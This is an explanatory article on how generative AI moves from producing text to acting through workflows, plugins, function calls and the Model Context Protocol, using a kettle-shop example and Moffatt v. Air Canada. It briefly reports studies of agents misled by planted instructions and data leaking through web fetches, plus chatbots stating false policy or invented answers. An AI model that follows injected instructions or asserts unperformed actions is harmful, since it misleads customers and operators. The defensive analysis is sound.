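# Levels of Autonomy in Generative AI, from Prompted Text to Agents That Act Through Plugins and Automation Software

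## What a language model produces and what it takes to act on it

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing text, images or sound and produces new material of the same kind. Its autonomy, or the extent to which it operates without a user's involvement, varies widely between products. They range from chat programs that draft a letter for someone else to send to agents, which are systems in which a model chooses the next step. Some agents can search a company's records and pay out money before anyone has checked. The same model can be used in both kinds of product. Much of the difference comes from the software around the model and the permissions people have given that software, so an account of autonomy has to begin with what the model does by itself.

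A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The trained model takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it one fragment at a time, adding each new fragment to the text it uses to predict the next. This continuation, called the output, may be prose, computer code or structured data such as a filled-in form. Many current models also handle images and sound, and what follows applies to them too.

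Suppose a kitchenware shop receives this email: "My kettle, order 4417, arrived broken. I want my £40 back." An employee pastes it into a chat program and asks for a polite reply. The email and the request together are the prompt. The output might read: "We are sorry about your kettle. We have refunded £40 to your card." No refund has been made, so the second sentence is false. It becomes true only if the employee reads the draft, agrees with it and issues the refund on the payment page before sending the email. If the employee closes the chat window instead, the customer receives neither a refund nor a reply.

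OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), its announcement of the first add-ons linking ChatGPT to other companies' services, that all a language model can do out of the box is "emit text". The text may contain useful instructions, but following them takes "another process".

ChatGPT can search the web and send email because it combines language models with other software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. The extra software that lets a model plan, pursue goals and affect the world is called scaffolding. OpenAI's 2023 statement is about the model itself, and it is still true.

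In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to send an email, checked the wording and clicked "Allow". The message arrived seconds later, although ChatGPT failed to attach a file. When the journalist made the same request to Google's Gemini, it replied that it could not send messages or access the journalist's accounts. Gemini can help draft an email, but it had no connection to the mailbox to send one.

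There are three ways to act on a language model's output. A person can do it, like the employee with the kettle. A program can follow a rule that a programmer wrote in advance, such as moving an email to a certain folder whenever the model labels it "refund request". Or the surrounding software can let the model call tools, which means the model generates the name of a function and the details it needs, and the software runs the function.

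Programs usually reach other programs through an application programming interface (API), which Bengio and colleagues define as a set of rules and protocols that software applications use to communicate. The shop's payment provider might offer an API that accepts a request with an order number and an amount and pays out the money. The request can look the same whether it came from an employee's click, a fixed rule or a model's tool call, so a mistake in generated text can lead to a mistaken payment without the model doing anything more.

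### Reading, writing and undoing

An action here is a change or a request made in another system. A read action only fetches information, for example by looking up order 4417 to check whether the customer paid £40. A write action changes something outside the conversation, for example by issuing a refund, sending an email or adding an entry to the customer's record. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes an earlier description of the same contrast, in which tools work by "pulling or pushing information".

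Designers have long used this line to limit what a model can do. OpenAI restricted its 2023 browsing plugin to GET requests, which fetch web pages, so it could not submit forms. The company said this reduces certain risks without eliminating them. Some risk remains because requesting a page sends its address to whoever runs the site, and the address can carry information, such as a customer's name, to someone who should not have it.

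Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, took recorded test runs of an AI agent, including some in which planted text tried to mislead it, and worked out where different approval rules would have paused the agent to ask a person. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to one particular action. A rule based on the distinction between reading and writing would have paused 18 of those actions. A rule that also treated fetching a web page as a possible leak, once the agent had read any data, would have paused all 29. The whole gain depends on how web fetching is classified, which illustrates that a tool meant only for reading may still leak data. The runs all came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

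Software also cannot always trust a tool's own label. Model Context Protocol (2026), the blog of an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, describes labels that developers can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. A tool without labels is assumed by default to be able to write and potentially destructive. The labels are only hints, and software must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

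Among write actions it matters a good deal whether anyone can take them back. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a formal version of the idea. An action *a* is reversible if there is a second action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

which means that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as though neither had happened. The paper separates the world from the text an agent has accumulated. The text is only data, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point. The world allows this for some actions and not for others. An unsent draft about a kettle falls on the easy side of that division: the employee deletes it and that is the end of the matter.

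The definition is clean, but it has nothing happening between the action and its reversal. In a working business other people are busy in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files. Whenever someone had edited a file after the agent did, putting back the saved copy removed the agent's change and erased the other person's work along with it. They therefore ask for more than the existence of an undo command. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. Their scheme has five classes, which for the kettle shop would work out roughly like this:

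| Class | What undoing it takes | In the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is nothing to undo | Looking up order 4417 |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Rewording an internal note on the order |
| Compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Ordering a new kettle from a supplier that accepts cancellations for a fixed fee |
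| Hard to recover | Another person's help, or effort without a clear limit | Paying £40 to the wrong customer |
| Irreversible | Nothing achieves it | Emailing the customer |

The email ranks as worse than the payment because the classes measure how far anyone can undo an action, not how much harm it does. A bank or an honest customer may return £40, but nobody can undo the customer's reading of an email. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* similarly says that an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo, and includes sending an email among its examples.

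It is less certain how well people can apply such classes. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a list of 536 tools, classing 333 as having no outside effect and 115 as irreversible. When Sufi then reviewed a selection of them with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest were higher. Classifying tools is difficult partly because the right class depends on circumstances that a tool's name does not reveal, such as who has already seen the change.

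### Words without actions: Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small-claims case from British Columbia is a good test of whether a system can cause harm when it only produces text and takes no write actions. The facts and figures come from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), and the sums are in Canadian dollars.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page where Air Canada had written that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt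 bought the ticket, bought another a few days later for the flight home, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle the dispute.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The airline owed that duty because Moffatt was its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable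 submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat window.

Air Canada's remaining argument was that the correct information was on the linked page. Rivers answered that Air Canada had given no reason why customers should check one part of its site against another, or why they should trust the linked page more than the chatbot. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and would have paid $979.48 at bereavement rates, so the damages were the difference, $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

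Moffatt acted on the chatbot's answer by buying two tickets. The chatbot itself had changed no booking and moved no money. Text still does nothing until someone uses it, but that person can be a customer rather than an employee with some sense of the company's policy. A customer may believe the chatbot and, as Rivers found, has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

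Meghan Higgins of the law firm Pinsent Masons discussed the case as an example of how courts will handle disputes over generative AI, but the chatbot probably did not use generative AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports that a spokesperson later said the airline had developed it before generative AI became available. Another law firm's note, McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, raises the possibility that it simply matched keywords to scripted answers, one of which was out of date. This hardly matters to the question of whether words alone can do damage, since Moffatt would have bought the same tickets after reading the same sentence from any source. It may matter more to the law. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer interviewed by National Magazine, asked whether it is reasonable for customers to rely on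 an AI's advice when they know that such systems make mistakes, a question Rivers did not have to answer.

The airline's and the shop's systems both produce text and take no actions in other systems. But in the shop, an employee reads the draft before the customer does, and can notice that the kettle cost £30 or that nobody has issued the refund the draft announces. On Air Canada's website, no employee read the reply before it reached the person who relied on it. Placing a system on a scale of autonomy therefore requires knowing who starts the work, who chooses the steps, and who approves the actions before they take effect, as well as what the system can produce.

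In the kettle shop, the employee decides to ask for a draft, knows that a refund comes before the email announcing it, and carries out both. Software can take over these roles separately. The TechRadar journalist started the work and kept approval through a button, but left ChatGPT to prepare the message and pass it to the mail service. At the airline, a customer's question started the exchange, and no one approved the reply before the customer received it.

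## Generated output that sets off conventional automation software

In the kettle shop, the employee has to work out what a customer wants, issue the refund and send the reply. Conventional automation software, which follows fixed rules that people wrote in advance, could do the last two jobs long before language models existed. It was much worse at the first, because customers write however they like. If the shop adds a model that only sorts the emails by what the customer wants, the whole sequence can run from email to payment without an employee.

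### Fixed rules before language models

A fixed rule usually has a trigger, a condition and an action. The trigger is the event that starts the rule, such as a new email or a set time of day. The condition is a test, and the software performs the action if the test succeeds. The web service IFTTT is named after this pattern, "if this, then that". Microsoft's automation service, Power Automate, works in much the same way, and Microsoft advises people to describe what they need in the form "When X happens, do Y". One of its examples checks whether items in a list have the title "USB" and, if so, sends an email.

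People can chain such rules into a workflow, a sequence whose steps and branches they fix in advance. The kettle shop might have one that starts every night at ten, finds orders the warehouse has marked as returned, checks that they haven't been refunded, and calls the payment provider's API to issue the refunds. This works because the "returned" box on each order is either ticked or unticked.

Many older programs have no API, so robotic process automation (RPA) operates them through the screen, as a person would. A script, called a bot, opens the order page, copies the order number, pastes it into the payment page and presses the refund button. Bots can run alongside a person at a computer (attended) or on their own (unattended). In SiliconANGLE's *Knowledge work automation in a post-RPA world* (2024), the analyst Jason Bloomberg called these bots brittle because any change to the data in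 an underlying system can break them. Bloomberg's firm has customers that make newer automation tools, but RPA makers describe a similar weakness. Automation Anywhere's *Automation and generative AI* warns that recorded steps may fail when a web page changes, and offers a fallback that uses generative AI.

Free text is harder to handle than a moved button because it is different every time. Suppose the shop writes a rule that issues a payment whenever an email contains the word "refund". The rule would miss the kettle email, in which the customer wrote "my £40 back", even if the shop added "money back" to the search. It would also issue a payment for an email that reads "No need for a refund, but could you send a new lid?" Microsoft acknowledges that it is nearly impossible to anticipate every input format and edge case when writing rules, and says that a workflow stops when it encounters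 something unexpected. The lid email is arguably worse than an input that stops the workflow, because the workflow would continue and make a payment the customer didn't request.

Businesses could already train a model to sort their mail or read their forms, but when Microsoft added GPT-4 to its document-processing tools in 2024, it described the older kind of model as needing lengthy training and frequent updates. With a language model, a business can write an instruction in plain English, perhaps with a few examples, and start the same day.

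### From an email to a payment

A training exercise in Microsoft's *Workflows* shows the basic design, in which a model's output determines which automated steps run next. When an email arrives at an order desk with "Order Management" in its subject, a step called Classify uses a model to put it in one of four categories: quote request, supplier delay, customer inquiry or other. Each category leads to its own branch. The model should classify the exercise's fake prize notification as "other", and the workflow then moves it to the archive folder. Oracle's *Workflow agents in AI Agent Studio* describes similar workflows, which an incoming email can start and which can include a language model as one step.

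The kettle shop could build its refund workflow like this:

1. A customer's email arrives, which is the trigger.
2. The workflow inserts the email into a prompt that the shop wrote once. The prompt lists the permitted labels and the details to extract.
3. The model returns a label and those details.
4. A program checks that the output has the required format.
5. A fixed rule branches. If the label is "refund_request", the order exists and the amount is no more than the customer paid, the workflow goes on to the next step. If a refund request fails either of those last two tests, the workflow leaves it for an employee. An email with any other label follows a different branch, which cannot pay a refund.
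6. The workflow sends the order number and the amount to the payment provider's API, and the provider pays £40.

For the kettle email, the model's output at the third step might be:

```json
{
  "label": "refund_request",
  "order_number": "4417",
  "amount_gbp": 40,
  "reason": "arrived broken"
}
```

Structured output is text laid out so that a program can find each item by name. It is written in JSON, a notation programs commonly use to exchange data. A schema defines which fields the output must have and what kind of value goes in each. Microsoft recommends a custom schema when later steps need strict fields "to branch on, write to columns, or send to an API".

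There are two common ways to hold a model to a schema. A program can check the finished output and, if it breaks the schema, reject it or ask for another attempt. Or, as the model generates each fragment, the software running it can block any continuation that would break the format. Both methods keep invalid output from reaching the payment system, such as a request with no order number, an amount written as "forty pounds" where the schema requires a number, or a label the shop never defined.

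Neither detects a wrong label. For example, a customer might write: "Order 4502 came today and it's lovely. Thanks for giving me the £40 back on the broken one." If the model labels this "refund_request" and fills in 4502 and 40, the JSON is valid. Order 4502, a kettle, exists and the customer did pay £40 for it, so the workflow issues a refund even though the kettle works.

A strict schema can even cause mistakes. If the shop requires an order number and the customer forgot to give one, the model may make one up because output without a number would be rejected. It is safer to allow an empty field and send those emails to an employee. Labels also need an option for emails that don't fit. Seeq, which makes software for analysing industrial data, advises people who build its workflows to include an "Other" category that leads to a safe fallback. Without one, an email asking about opening hours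 would have to go into the wrong category.

Further fixed rules can catch some of the errors that a format check misses. In a later part of Microsoft's exercise, a model returns a product code, the quantity in stock and a true-or-false field called "risk", which should be true when the stock is zero. An output with a stock of 0 and a risk of "false" would satisfy the schema but contradict itself, and a one-line rule could catch it. The shop's fifth step similarly compares the amount with the order record. But the shop's only evidence of what the customer wants is the email, so the label is hard to check without reading the email again.

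### What small error rates cost

The following figures are invented for illustration. The shop receives 1,000 emails, of which 100 ask for a refund. The model misses 5% of those 100 and wrongly labels 2% of the other 900 as refund requests.

| | Model's label: refund request | Model's label: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer wants a refund | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Customer does not | 18 | 882 | 900 |
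| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

If all 113 emails labelled as refund requests pass the later checks and each refund is £40, the shop pays out £720 by mistake, and five customers who asked for their money do not get it. An error rate of 2% makes 18 of the 113 payments wrong, about 16%, because it applies to the other 900 emails, which far outnumber the 95 real requests among the 113.

In general, let *p* be the share of emails that ask for a refund, *m* the share of those that the model misses, and *f* the share of the remaining emails that it wrongly labels. Then

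share of payments that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*].

With *p* at 10%, this gives the 16% above. Now suppose the shop finds a better courier, fewer kettles break, and only 2% of emails ask for a refund. The model is as accurate as before, but just over half of the payments are now wrong. The shop therefore can't reliably estimate wrong payments in the sixth month from an error rate it measured in the first, unless it also knows how its mail has changed.

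The shop can have an employee check every email labelled as a refund request before paying the refund. The employee would read 113 emails rather than 1,000. If they spot every mistake, the check saves £720, so it is worthwhile as long as reading an email costs less than about £6.37. It does not help the five customers whose requests the model missed, because their emails are among the 887 with other labels.

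Microsoft's order-desk exercise uses such a check for customer questions. One model sorts the email, another drafts an answer, and the workflow sends it only after a reviewer clicks "Yes". Microsoft also has an optional setting that makes an AI step email someone and wait for a reply only when its confidence is too low to continue. This leaves people even less to read, but no one checks a wrong label that the model returns with high confidence.

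A real shop would need to measure its own error rates. In June 2026 Microsoft released a way to test a workflow's AI step separately before deployment, which would produce figures like the 5% and 2%. The test emails would have to resemble the shop's real mail, including awkward thank-you notes.

### Whether to call this autonomy

Without the employee's check, nobody at the shop is involved between the customer's email and the payment, but the system is still not an agent. The model only supplies a label and copies a few details from the email. The shop decided in advance that the workflow would look up the order, what would count as a valid claim and what would happen next. An agent would choose its next action based on earlier results, but this model doesn't receive those results.

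People disagree about whether this kind of system is autonomous. On one view, it is autonomous if it runs unattended. Microsoft's exercise describes workflows as "the autonomous side of Copilot Studio", its tool for building agents and workflows, because they start from a trigger and run to completion "with no one watching". This view has some merit, since if the shop loses £40, it hardly matters how many steps the model picked. But it also makes the nightly rule for returned goods, which contains no model, and the timer on a central-heating boiler just as autonomous.

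On the other view, autonomy depends on who decided what to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, understand autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They consider AI agents distinctive because they can plan and carry out sequences of actions without step-by-step guidance. The refund workflow, by contrast, received all its guidance in advance. Their scale runs from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy), and the workflow seems closest to A.1, at which a system can carry out a single automated task. The fit is loose because at A.1 a person also directly oversees all other tasks.

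Microsoft's own usage is inconsistent. In announcing tools for combining agents with workflows, Microsoft says that businesses cannot always rely on "agent autonomy" and that workflows provide consistency.

Much of this dispute is about the word "autonomy". Both sides can agree that nobody watches the refund workflow and that people fixed its steps. If autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without a user's involvement, the workflow has a lot of autonomy but very little choice. The more practical disagreement is about how much supervision it needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents which only execute predefined workflows may need minimal oversight, while those that act independently may need more rigorous verification and monitoring. Minimal oversight is reasonable for the nightly rule, because the shop can say in advance exactly which orders it will refund. Once a model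 supplies the label, the shop can still list everything the workflow might do, but it can't say in advance which emails will trigger each action. In the example, that uncertainty costs £720 per thousand emails, which looks like a good reason to check a predefined workflow more closely when it contains a model.

### Workflows that a model writes

A model can also draft a workflow before it runs. In Power Automate, a person describes what they want in writing, and Microsoft's assistant Copilot generates a trigger and one or more actions. The person accepts or changes the draft, checks the connections to other services and saves it. Microsoft recommends then testing the workflow. A workflow that contains only fixed steps runs without the model. Microsoft's *Power Automate FAQ* distinguishes using a model to build a workflow from using one inside a workflow, for instance to classify text.

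Other companies offer similar tools. Automation Anywhere has an assistant that builds and updates automations from a description. According to SiliconANGLE, Bardeen's software converts the description into a restricted formal language. The result is a deterministic workflow, which does the same thing every time it receives the same input.

When the model only writes the workflow's rules, its mistakes are consistent. If the shop wants automatic refunds below £50 and the model writes "above £50", the workflow will get every case wrong, but anyone who reads the rule can find the error and fix it for good. A model that sorts mail within the workflow gets a few emails wrong, and nobody can find those errors by reading the workflow. One review before launch is therefore far more useful when the model has only written the rules.

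Someone still has to review the generated automation carefully. Microsoft's newer Workflows agent builds automations for its office programs from a plain description. Microsoft tells users to always review and test what the agent generates, and warns that it may pick the wrong site or channel when names are similar. A summary of customer complaints could then go to the wrong group of colleagues every morning.

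The Workflows agent also shows how easily one workflow can combine the two uses of a model. In Microsoft's main example, a workflow starts each weekday morning, goes through the last day's unread emails, picks out the important ones and sorts them into three groups. A model wrote that sequence, and because no fixed rule defines "important", a model also has to judge the emails every morning. Reading the workflow once will not reveal how well the model judges them.

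Workflows written this way can also outlast the tool that wrote them. Microsoft warns that if someone uninstalls the Workflows agent without first deleting its automations, they keep running in the background and may read data and take actions. The person cannot change or delete them until they reinstall the agent.

### Choosing among actions that people approved

Generative actions, a feature of Power Automate, give a model more to decide. Microsoft's *Use generative actions in cloud flows (preview)* explains that a person states only the intent, and the AI chooses the actions and their order. The software first suggests a list of actions, which the person can accept, reject or add to, and it uses only actions on the final list. In a preview mode, it shows its reasoning and pauses before acting. Microsoft's example is approving requests based on incoming emails and company policy.

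If the kettle shop had something like this, it might approve four actions: looking up an order, paying a refund, ordering a replacement and emailing the customer. The model could then send one customer a replacement and another a refund without the shop having written a rule for either. It could not delete the customer database, which is not on the list, but it could still refund the wrong person. Microsoft says that generative actions never take an action outside their plan, but that they might call the wrong one of those available. It also says that someone could hide instructions in material the AI retrieves, and that the AI could then try to follow them. An approved list limits the kinds of damage that are possible, but the damage a shop most wants to prevent may come from an action it had to approve.

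In practice, the shop could not have used the feature for refunds. According to Microsoft's documentation, it supports only nine connections, including Outlook, Teams and Excel, and none of them is a payment service. Cancelling the surrounding workflow also does not stop a generative action that is already running; someone has to cancel that action separately.

The feature's future is unclear. In *Create generative actions in cloud flows*, Microsoft planned a public preview for December 2024 and a general release for April 2025. A walk-through on the blog SharePains, with screenshots from January 2026, found the feature still in preview and unable to return output, although the screen had output fields. Microsoft's *Generative actions (Preview)* still lists the feature under that name, but Microsoft did not include it among the Power Automate features planned for April to September 2026.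 Microsoft's *AI actions (Preview)* describes another feature, the one the Workflows agent depends on, in almost the same words.

The idea has reached ordinary use in a different product, Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *Invoke agents as workflow steps with the agent node* (2026) gives September 2026 as the general release date for a step that hands part of a workflow to an agent. The agent decides which of its tools to use, in what order and with what details, and then the workflow resumes its fixed sequence. Microsoft also suggests the reverse arrangement for refunds, where an agent decides that a customer should have a refund, then calls a fixed workflow that checks the decision against business rules, makes the payment and sends the confirmation. Those rules can stop a refund that is too large or too late, but they will probably let through one that the customer never asked for.

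## Plugins that connect a model to applications and live data

In the refund workflow, the shop decided in advance when a program would look up an order. With a plugin, the model's output determines this during a conversation. A plugin is a package that describes one or more outside services to the model so that it can request data or actions from them. OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. With the right plugin, an employee at the kettle shop could have asked about order 4417 in ordinary words and received an answer based on the shop's records.

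### One request from start to finish

To build one of these plugins, a developer supplied an API, a specification and a manifest, as OpenAI explained at the launch. The API does the work, such as finding an order. The specification lists the requests the API accepts and the replies it gives, in a standard notation called OpenAPI. The manifest is a short file that names and describes the plugin and links to the specification. The kettle shop's might have looked like this, without the logo, contact details and sign-in settings:

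```json
{
  "schema_version": "v1",
  "name_for_human": "Kettle Shop Orders",
  "name_for_model": "kettle_shop_orders",
  "description_for_human": "Looks up orders and refunds.",
  "description_for_model": "Finds an order by its number. Use it for any question about what a customer bought, paid or got back.",
  "api": { "url": "/openapi.json" }
}
```

The employee sees the description for humans when choosing a plugin. ChatGPT's software puts documentation about the plugin into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it generates the next fragment. The model gets both the employee's question and its information about the order system from this context, without being retrained for the shop.

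Suppose the employee asks: "Did order 4417 cost £40, and have we refunded it?" The context doesn't contain the answer, but it does describe a service that could find it. The model therefore generates a request:

```json
{
  "function": "get_order",
  "arguments": { "order_number": "4417" }
}
```

This is a tool call, and it is still only text. ChatGPT's software recognises it, sends the matching request to the shop's API and waits for the reply:

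```json
{
  "order_number": "4417",
  "item": "kettle",
  "paid_gbp": 40,
  "refunded_gbp": 0
}
```

The software adds this reply to the context, and the model continues from there: "Yes, the customer paid £40, and you haven't refunded it." A program connects to the shop's computers, and the model only generates text before and after it does.

If the shop had also offered a function called `pay_refund`, a call to it would have looked much the same, with an amount added. The software would have sent it the same way, and £40 would have left the shop's account. The model could also write "I have refunded £40" without generating any call. *Plugins in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the current version, warns users of the plugin for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, that a chat response alone does not confirm that a trade went through.

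Within a day of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison built a plugin that he describes in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (Willison, 2023). It connected ChatGPT to a database about Datasette, his open-source tool for publishing data, which has plugins of its own. When asked for the most popular Datasette plugins, ChatGPT generated a database query that sorted them by their number of user stars and took the top five. The database returned five names, with 44 to 84 stars each, and ChatGPT turned them into a readable list. Willison had not written that query or any rule about popularity. The model could already write queries in the language, so the plugin's description only had to add a few hints about the database's dialect.

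The hints didn't always work. ChatGPT kept trying a command that Datasette forbids, so Willison repeated the warning against it in the description, though he later suspected that ChatGPT had not been reloading the file. Worse, ChatGPT sometimes looked up the right data and then invented an answer, seemingly when the database returned a lot of text. Willison theorized that ChatGPT cut off the end of the text to make it fit and the model made up the missing part. For the kettle shop, a record of a successful lookup therefore doesn't prove that the answer matches the order.

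### Earlier experiments with tools

Researchers had already shown that language models could work this way. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model generated commands to search, follow links and quote passages. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. OpenAI cited this work as one motivation for its browsing plugin.

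WebGPT needed special training to use one tool, but *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt could be enough. The model wrote a thought, took an action such as looking up a Wikipedia page, received the result, and repeated the cycle. Its success rate was higher than that of systems trained specifically for the same tasks, by 34 percentage points in a simulated household and 10 in a simulated online shop. Willison described the plugin mechanism as similar to the ReAct pattern.

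In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a model to use tools when they help. They had the model insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, and then ran the calls. They kept a call only if its result made the words that followed easier to predict, then trained the model on the text with those calls included. With a calculator, the resulting model beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, on three sets of arithmetic word problems.

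In all three projects, the researchers picked the tools. The 2023 plugins let any company that OpenAI admitted to the programme add a tool to ChatGPT by describing it, without changing the model.

### What the first plugins added

OpenAI compared plugins to "eyes and ears" for a model because they could supply information "too recent, too personal, or too specific" to be in its training data. OpenAI's own browsing plugin searched the web through Microsoft's Bing and showed which sites it had used. OpenAI also published the code for a retrieval plugin, which an organisation could run itself to search files, notes or emails and add the best-matching passages to the conversation. The kettle shop could have used it to find the right paragraph of its returns policy. Because the retrieval plugin had no effect on anything outside the chat, OpenAI considered unauthorised access to private data its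 main risk.

OpenAI's other plugin, the code interpreter, let a model write a short Python program, have OpenAI's computers run it, and read the result. This helped with arithmetic, because a model that adds up 300 refunds by predicting the next fragment of text may well get the total wrong. Early users found the plugin most useful for mathematics, data analysis and converting files.

Other companies' plugins could also take actions, such as ordering food or booking flights. The first came from twelve organisations, including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable and Slack. The user chose which plugins to enable at the start of a conversation, and the model decided when to call them.

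OpenAI's own tools were more restricted than other companies' plugins. The browser could only fetch pages, and code in the interpreter could not reach the internet. OpenAI had isolated the interpreter to keep generated code from having unintended effects in the real world. It accepted that this made the tool less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff". The plugins that could change something outside ChatGPT were therefore mainly those from other companies.

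### One connection to thousands of applications

Zapier sells conventional automation, in which a trigger in one application starts an action in another. By 2023 the company had spent about a decade building connections to more than 5,000 applications. Bryan Helmig, its chief technology officer, told Tan (2023) in *Building APIs for AI* that Zapier had simplified each of its more than 20,000 actions so that a model could call it as a separate tool.

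Zapier's plugin let ChatGPT reach many applications through one connection. A shop that kept its mail in Gmail, its stock in a spreadsheet and its staff chat in Slack would otherwise have needed a separate plugin for each, and many applications had none. Users could now request in a chat the same actions that had previously required a fixed trigger.

Mike Knoop, another of Zapier's founders, explained the process to Asplund in *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future*. The user first signed in to Zapier and chose the actions ChatGPT could use. ChatGPT then sent Zapier an instruction in plain English, such as "Find the latest email from Jan in my inbox". Zapier used a second language model to convert the instruction into the details Gmail's API required. It then added the user's stored credentials, sent the request and shortened the reply before returning it.

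Replies had to be shortened because models at the time could take in only a limited amount of text. A reply from Gmail could exceed 10,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and much of it was code meant for machines. Zapier guaranteed replies of at most 350 tokens, or roughly 260 English words. This may have prevented the kind of cut-off text that Willison blamed for invented answers, but Zapier's software chose what to leave out without having seen the whole conversation.

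With two models in sequence, ChatGPT could make the wrong request, or Zapier's model could misinterpret a correct one. Zapier let users reduce this risk by making some of the choices themselves. For example, a user could set the Slack channel in advance and leave only the message to the model, since posting in the wrong channel usually matters more than wording a message badly. A user could also allow ChatGPT to draft emails but not send them. An employee at the kettle shop could then delete a bad draft, whereas a sent email can't be undone.

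The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) contrasted OpenAI's caution about code with its Zapier partnership. OpenAI had cut the interpreter off from the internet so that generated code could not affect the world directly, but it had also connected ChatGPT to over 50,000 actions, according to the post. The two decisions are somewhat more consistent than they sound, because code with internet access might send anything to anyone, whereas Zapier ran only the actions a user had selected. But a selected action could still send a real email, even with the interpreter isolated.

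Knoop thought that special interfaces for models were a "short-term crutch", and that models would eventually use software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as people do. He was right that models would learn to do this, and by July 2026 ChatGPT could click and type in the programs on a user's computer. But companies have continued to build interfaces for models, and OpenAI has brought plugins back.

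### From plugins to apps and back again

In June 2023 OpenAI made tool calls available to developers outside ChatGPT. According to *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023), the company had trained new versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to detect when a function was needed and to generate the call as JSON. A developer could describe a function called `send_email`, for example, and the model would turn "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" into a call with an address and a message. OpenAI's software sent the requests for plugins, but with function calling the developer's program received the call and could run, change or ignore it. OpenAI advised developers to ask the user before any action with real-world impact.

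OpenAI also suggested describing an imaginary function that takes a list of people's names and birthdays, so that the model would extract those details from an article as structured data. A tool call is the same kind of structured output as the label and amount in the shop's refund workflow, and it leads to an action only if a program carries it out.

The original plugins lasted about a year. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, users could no longer start new conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. OpenAI had replaced plugins with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that people can make without programming. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPTs could do everything plugins could and more. Low demand may have been another reason. Willison used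 OpenAI's browsing and code tools every day but had found no plugin from another company worth keeping. He agreed with fellow blogger Matt Rickard that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website. This is one enthusiast's experience, but it is consistent with OpenAI's decision to keep browsing and code execution when it dropped the plugin store.

When OpenAI launched plugins, it predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to AI. Twenty months later, its competitor Anthropic released the one that caught on, the Model Context Protocol. The problem, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), was that "every new data source requires its own custom implementation". If ten AI products each need to reach 50 services, developers might have to build 500 connections. With a shared standard, they could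 build one connector for each product and one for each service, or 60 in all.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the connector for a service is a program called a server. It can offer a model tools to call, resources to read and ready-made prompts (Willison, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). The kettle shop's server might offer an order lookup as a tool, the returns policy as a resource and a prompt for answering complaints. The same server would work with any product that supports those parts of MCP. Models can both read and change data through MCP (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools*, 2024). Zapier now directs users of its old plugin to an MCP version that reaches more than 9,000 applications and 40,000 actions.

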